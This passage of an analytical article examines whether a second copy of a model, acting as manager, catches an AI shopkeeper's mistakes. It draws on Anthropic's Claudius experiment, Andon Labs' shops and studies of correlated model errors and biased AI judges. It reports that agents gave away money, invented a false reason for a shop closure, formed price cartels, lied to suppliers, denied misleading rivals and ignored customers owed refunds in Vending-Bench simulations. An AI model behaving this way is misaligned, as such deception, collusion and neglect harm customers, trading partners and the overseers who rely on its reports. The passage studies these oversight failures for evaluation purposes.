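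A simple fix would be a shared list of purchases. Before starting a checkout, an agent would put its name next to the item, and the software would stop any other agent from buying it. This would not require either agent to have good judgment, or even to read the other's messages in time. The list would not prevent an unwise discount, because both agents could know about it and still approve it.

### Andon's later shop and café

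Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Its agents run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and the café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg writes that each operation has a lead agent that acts as chief executive, and sub-agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics for it.

On this account, Andon chose a structure closer to Clothius's role than to Seymour Cash's original role, since each sub-agent has its own area of work. But the article doesn't name the models, so we don't know whether the lead agent and its sub-agents use the same one. It also doesn't say whether the lead agent checks the sub-agents' decisions or mainly hands out tasks.

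Other descriptions make the division of work less clear. Petersson told Latent Space that basically the same agent ran the vending machines, the shop, the café and the company's robots. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Andon Market's agent, Luna, presents a wide range of decisions as Luna's own, including contacting vendors, setting prices, ordering stock and scheduling staff. These accounts could all be true if Luna is the lead agent and its post includes work it passed on to sub-agents.

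An agent's description of its own work also needs checking. Backlund said that Luna had told people the shop was closing at weekends to give the team a break, but its scheduling tool showed that it had assigned staff to those days. Luna had lost track of the tool and started keeping the schedule in its own notes, which became a mess. It then apparently made up a reason for the closure. A separate agent responsible only for the schedule might have prevented this if it had used the right tool and Luna had consulted it.

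The café had a similar problem with buying. The founders told Latent Space that its agent ordered a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and the tomatoes rotted. The founders did not say whether a procurement sub-agent placed the order. If one did, it may not have known the opening date, and dividing the work would then have caused the waste. But if the agent knew the date and ordered anyway, it judged badly.

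People are also more involved in these businesses than some of the publicity suggests. Lichtenberg's article describes them as running "without a single human decision-maker", but in Andon Market's post, Luna says it asks "the Board" for help with broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertainty about strategy. The Board presumably consists of people at Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's staff.

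Andon Labs has reasons to publicise both the successes and the failures of its agents. Its businesses attract more attention when they seem to run themselves, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an article about the café, reports that the company also presents itself as a safety firm that stress-tests AI agents. In the same article, Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. He warns that an AI manager could cause harm if it lacks the necessary organisation around it and people overlook its mistakes.

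## Why the agents failed alike: shared weights, instructions or information

Anthropic writes that it makes sense that Seymour Cash, the manager, shared many of Claudius's blind spots, because the two were the same underlying model. It also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them approach business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

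Training to be helpful could explain why each agent was too generous, and shared weights could explain why both were wrong about the same cases. Two generous agents will often make the same bad decision even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each independently approves 80% of bad requests, both will approve 64% of them. The manager's eight approvals for every refusal could therefore come from leniency alone, and they don't show that copies of a model tend to fail together.

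Helpfulness also doesn't explain every mistake. It fits the discounts, the onion contract and the nights the agents spent congratulating each other. But Claudius wasn't being helpful when it charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge that had it for free, or when it offered a security guard less than the minimum wage.

### Instructions and information

One rival explanation is that the agents had poor instructions. The phase one prompt that Anthropic published already included a profit goal, but an instruction to make money doesn't specify what to do when a customer with a sad story asks for 10% off. The manager's prompt, however forceful, may have had the same gap. The same small group set up both agents, so if they failed to foresee a danger, they probably warned neither agent about it.

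Another possible reason the two agents failed together is that they read the same text. Seymour Cash got much of its information from Claudius, so a manager built on any model would have started from the same incomplete account.

Changing one thing about the manager at a time, while keeping Claudius the same, would distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the number of mistakes both agents make.

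| Explanation | Give the manager another company's model | Give the manager a better prompt | Give the manager its own records instead of Claudius's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared weights** | Far fewer shared mistakes | Little change | Little change |
| **Training to be helpful** | Little change if the new model has similar training | Some improvement, which may fade under pleading | Some improvement, because the manager hears less pleading |
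| **Poor instructions** | Little change | Far fewer shared mistakes | Little change |
| **Same text** | Little change | Little change, unless the prompt tells the manager to look elsewhere | Far fewer shared mistakes |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case each change would help a little. Switching the manager to another company's model is the best way to tell the shared-weights explanation from the helpfulness one, because other companies also train their models to be helpful assistants. The new manager might have different blind spots and still be just as lenient with customers.

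Anthropic should have records of at least 900 approvals and refusals by the manager, so it could run this experiment by replaying the requests to another company's model, the same Claude model with a new prompt, and the same Claude model with the shop's accounts in place of Claudius's messages. People would first have to decide which requests should have been refused.

The shop itself provides only weaker evidence. Anthropic says that better prompts curbed both the unwise discounts and the manager's nightly rambling, which supports the instructions explanation, although the shop also changed models during those months. The onion contract counts against a mere lack of information, because the manager, Seymour Cash, wrote the terms itself and had all the necessary figures. The mistake over the forged board documents is harder to assign to one explanation. Both agents recognised the documents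 as a probable fraud and went wrong later, in a conversation where each was reading the other's messages.

### The arithmetic of a second check

How much a manager helps depends on how often it misses a fault and on whether it misses the same faults as the shopkeeper. Suppose each agent misses a faulty deal with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one agent's misses tell us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same deals. The probability that both miss a particular faulty deal is:

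p² + r·p(1 − p)

The p² is the overlap we would expect if the two agents were independent. The rest is the extra overlap, called the covariance. When two events have the same variance, their correlation r is the covariance divided by that variance. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance is r × p(1 − p).

The next table uses p = 0.3, so each agent misses 30% of faulty deals. This number is illustrative, because Anthropic's report gives neither p nor r for the shop.

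| Correlation (r) | Faulty deals that both agents miss | Share of Claudius's misses that the manager catches |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9% | 70% |
| **0.3** | About 15% | 49% |
| **0.6** | About 22% | 28% |
| **1** | 30% | None |

Without a manager, Claudius would let 30% of faulty deals through. An independent manager would reduce this to 9%, but one whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 with Claudius's would reduce it only to about 22%. At a correlation of 1, the manager would not reduce it at all and would still cost money to run.

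The correlation can be high even if the two agents run on different models. Suppose that for 20% of faulty deals, the text both agents read leaves out what the goods cost, so neither can see the problem. For the other 80%, each agent misses one deal in eight, independently of the other. Each agent then misses 30% of all faulty deals, 20% for lack of information and 10% through its own mistakes. About 21% of faulty deals get past both agents, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The shop would get almost the same result as in the row for 0.6, and replacing the manager's model would not improve it.

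By the same arithmetic, a different model might be worth using as the manager even if it is less capable. At a correlation of 0.6, the manager misses 72% of the faulty deals that Claudius has already missed. A manager whose errors were fully independent would catch more of them as long as it missed fewer than 72% of faulty deals overall, which is a low standard. However, no available model may be fully independent of Claude.

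The formula leaves out false alarms. A manager that refused every deal would never miss a faulty one, but the shop would soon lose its customers.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and HuggingFace's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

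When two models both got a Helm question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r in the formula measures whether they tend to be wrong about the same questions, so the 60% can't be entered as a correlation of 0.6. It does suggest that models from different companies are far from independent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

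After accounting for other features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered much more than the company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair.

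This means that a capable model from another company might still have shared some of Claudius's blind spots. But Kim and colleagues compared different models, not two copies of one model with different jobs. Two copies that read identical text calculate identical probabilities, so their overlap starts out as high as it can be. The leaderboards don't measure how much a manager's prompt reduces that overlap.

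Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that one model's answers to the same task varied surprisingly little. For example, the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had learned from, and changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not fix this. Answers varied even less in models further trained on human preferences, a common way to make a model a helpful assistant. This somewhat supports Anthropic's suspicion about training. However, a model can write similar code every time and still change its discount policy when someone changes its prompt, as Claudius apparently did.

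Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms all used one model and got the same ranking, 75% of applicants would receive no interview. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% would receive none. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none. Using different models removed much of the overlap but left far more than independent choices would. Some of the remaining overlap was presumably legitimate, since good judges should agree that certain applicants don't suit the job.

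### Models that judge other models

A manager has to assess somebody else's proposal, which is a different task from answering a question. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge an answer more leniently when it comes from a similar model.

A measure of how alike two models are should not simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if they are independent (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its maximum possible value. If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

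Goel and colleagues changed this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and to use the probability each model gave to every option instead of only its top choice. Their score is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises towards 1 as the models' answers become more alike.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judged models wrote free-form answers, and the judges marked each one right or wrong without seeing the correct solution. They measured resemblance separately, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

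Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between resemblance and marks. Much of this could reflect real quality, because a capable judge resembles other capable models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

In one example, the judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge overrated the Qwen model by 30 points and the Llama model by 16.

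Kim and colleagues found a similar bias with a simpler method, in which one model judged others by using its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they shared some of its wrong answers. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when they differed from its own. A manager that worked this way would approve Claudius's mistakes when it shared them, and might also overrule a good decision that it would not have made itself.

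Both methods left the judge to rely on its own knowledge. A manager that assesses a price without knowing what the goods cost is in a similar position, as Seymour Cash may often have been. A manager that can see the purchase cost has something like an answer key, so its resemblance to the shopkeeper should matter less. Neither study tested this directly, but Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to check and correct a judge's marks.

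Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Both studies date from the first half of 2025. If the trend has continued since then, using another company's model for the manager may provide less independence than it used to.

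A separate experiment supports using a different model as supervisor. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers labelled by smaller ones, across 12 pairings and 15 tasks. The larger model tended to improve more when the two models' initial mistakes were less similar. Even a less capable supervisor could help if its labels contained information the larger model lacked. However, this supervision worked through training, whereas Seymour Cash's approvals did not change Claudius's weights.

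These results make Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but they don't confirm it for the shop. Goel and colleagues say they found only correlations. The direct test would have been to make a model less similar to a judge while keeping its abilities the same, and they couldn't do that. The leaderboard questions also have correct answers, and no one presses the model for a different one. An agent might recognize that a discount loses money, as Claudius did when an employee questioned the staff discount, and still give it.

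### When a copy can still help

A second copy of a model can be useful even if it has the same knowledge as the first, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks of this kind, citing work by Song and colleagues. In a shop, finding a supplier for Dutch chocolate milk takes a search and several comparisons, while checking that the selling price is above the purchase cost takes one subtraction. A shopkeeper agent handling a dozen customers might get the price wrong, and a copy of the same model that only had to compare two numbers would probably catch the error.

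This fits the Andon agent that cancelled its $1 sale after someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, since the question led the agent to do a calculation it had not done before.

Under the formula, a copy can still be useful. In the illustrative example, two copies with a correlation of 0.6 would catch 28% of each other's misses. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how much the mistakes and the extra copy cost, and on how many good deals the manager blocks.

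Discounts are harder to check than prices. The manager can calculate how much a discount costs, but to judge whether a disappointed customer deserves one, it has to rely on inclinations it shares with the shopkeeper. The onion contract was between the two in difficulty. A manager could have worked out from the terms that the shop's possible loss had no limit, but only if it had thought to check.

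Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity between models may matter even when checking is easy. A judge may prefer answers written in a style like its own, and the advantage of checking an answer over producing one may be larger when a different model checks it. A same-model manager would therefore be most useful when it has a short list of specific questions and direct access to the figures, and least useful when the shopkeeper asks whether the manager agrees.

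### Whether Claude is always too kind

Andon Labs' later simulations suggest that training did not make every Claude model indulgent, and that some version of Claude could be a suitable manager for a shop that loses money through kindness.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a successor to the simulation that preceded the office shop, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately.

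Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, organised a cartel in the Arena and raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also directed its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. When competitors badly needed stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup.

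In July, Claude Opus 5 went further, proposing or joining price cartels in all six of its Arena games and breaking 11 agreements with its rivals, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. Opus 5 also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged retail prices favorable to it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

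Opus 5's treatment of customers is the clearest contrast with the office shop, where Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 across the six games. According to Inc. Russia, the model never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored messages from people who were owed a refund.

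Newer models were not always more ruthless. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models, and that Andon found none of the earlier models' deceptive behaviour in it. A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme.

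The behaviour changed again in September, when Opus 5.5 joined no cartels and decided against colluding about thirty times, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its previous distributor had charged. This was not a lapse of memory, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

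### Why the simulation and the shop differ

The instructions may explain part of the difference. The system prompt that Andon Labs published for Vending-Bench 2 contains, word for word, the phase one shop's sentence about generating profits with popular products, but adds that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. That gives an agent a reason to ignore a customer who wants a refund, whereas Claudius had to work out for itself how to weigh profit against goodwill.

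The shop also ran on different models, Sonnet versions from 2025, while the most ruthless results came from Opus and Fable models in 2026. Because the prompt, the model and the setting all differed, the comparison does not show that Sonnet 4.0 would have been a tougher manager if told that only the bank balance mattered.

The simulated setting may matter most, since no colleague returns to the chat the next morning and, according to Inc. Russia, the models knew they were in a simulation. The researchers acknowledged that the results were closer to separate observations than to a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. Petersson, of Andon Labs, still thought the results deserved attention, because people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has yet shown that current models do.

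A version of the helpfulness explanation could still fit these results. A model that tries to satisfy whoever is instructing it might give discounts when staff plead for them on Slack, and fix prices when the only goal in its system prompt is to make money. Claude would then have been helpful in both cases, but to different people. However, Anthropic suspected that the models acted like a friend who wants to be nice. That does not describe Opus 5, which ignored the simulated customers who wrote to it for help.

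Records from real vending machines would be a better test than the simulation. By August 2025, Andon Labs had used six different language models in its machines and served more than 500 people. If models from other companies gave away as much as Claude did, that would suggest the cause was the training that all assistants receive, or the setup of the shops. If Claude was unusually generous, the cause would more likely be something specific to Claude.

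### Copies of a ruthless model

The simulations weaken the claim that Claude is always too kind, but not the claim that copies of a model tend to fail alike, because the shared fault could be greed as easily as generosity. If one copy of Opus 5 ran the shop and another managed it, the manager might stop the shopkeeper from giving away tungsten cubes but approve the cartel.

Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none. Runs of the same model therefore resembled each other in this respect, while two models from the same company behaved in opposite ways. This offers some support for the idea that behaviour depends more on a particular model's weights than on which company made it. The evidence is limited because each model faced the same kind of situation with the same kind of prompt every time, and none of the copies had the job of supervising another.

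The cartels were not limited to Claude. All three models in the games with Opus 5 agreed to fix prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, according to Inc. Russia. Sol asked its rivals not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once they had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and when Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a penalty. A manager model from another company might therefore have approved the same scheme, because the competition and the instructions rewarded all the models for fixing prices.

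According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 once noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements by proposing to divide up products or set minimum prices. The manager in the newsroom had likewise identified the forged documents as a probable fraud before accepting them. A second copy of Opus 5 might spot the legal problem just as quickly, so the useful test would be whether it still refused after the first copy had explained how much money the cartel would make.
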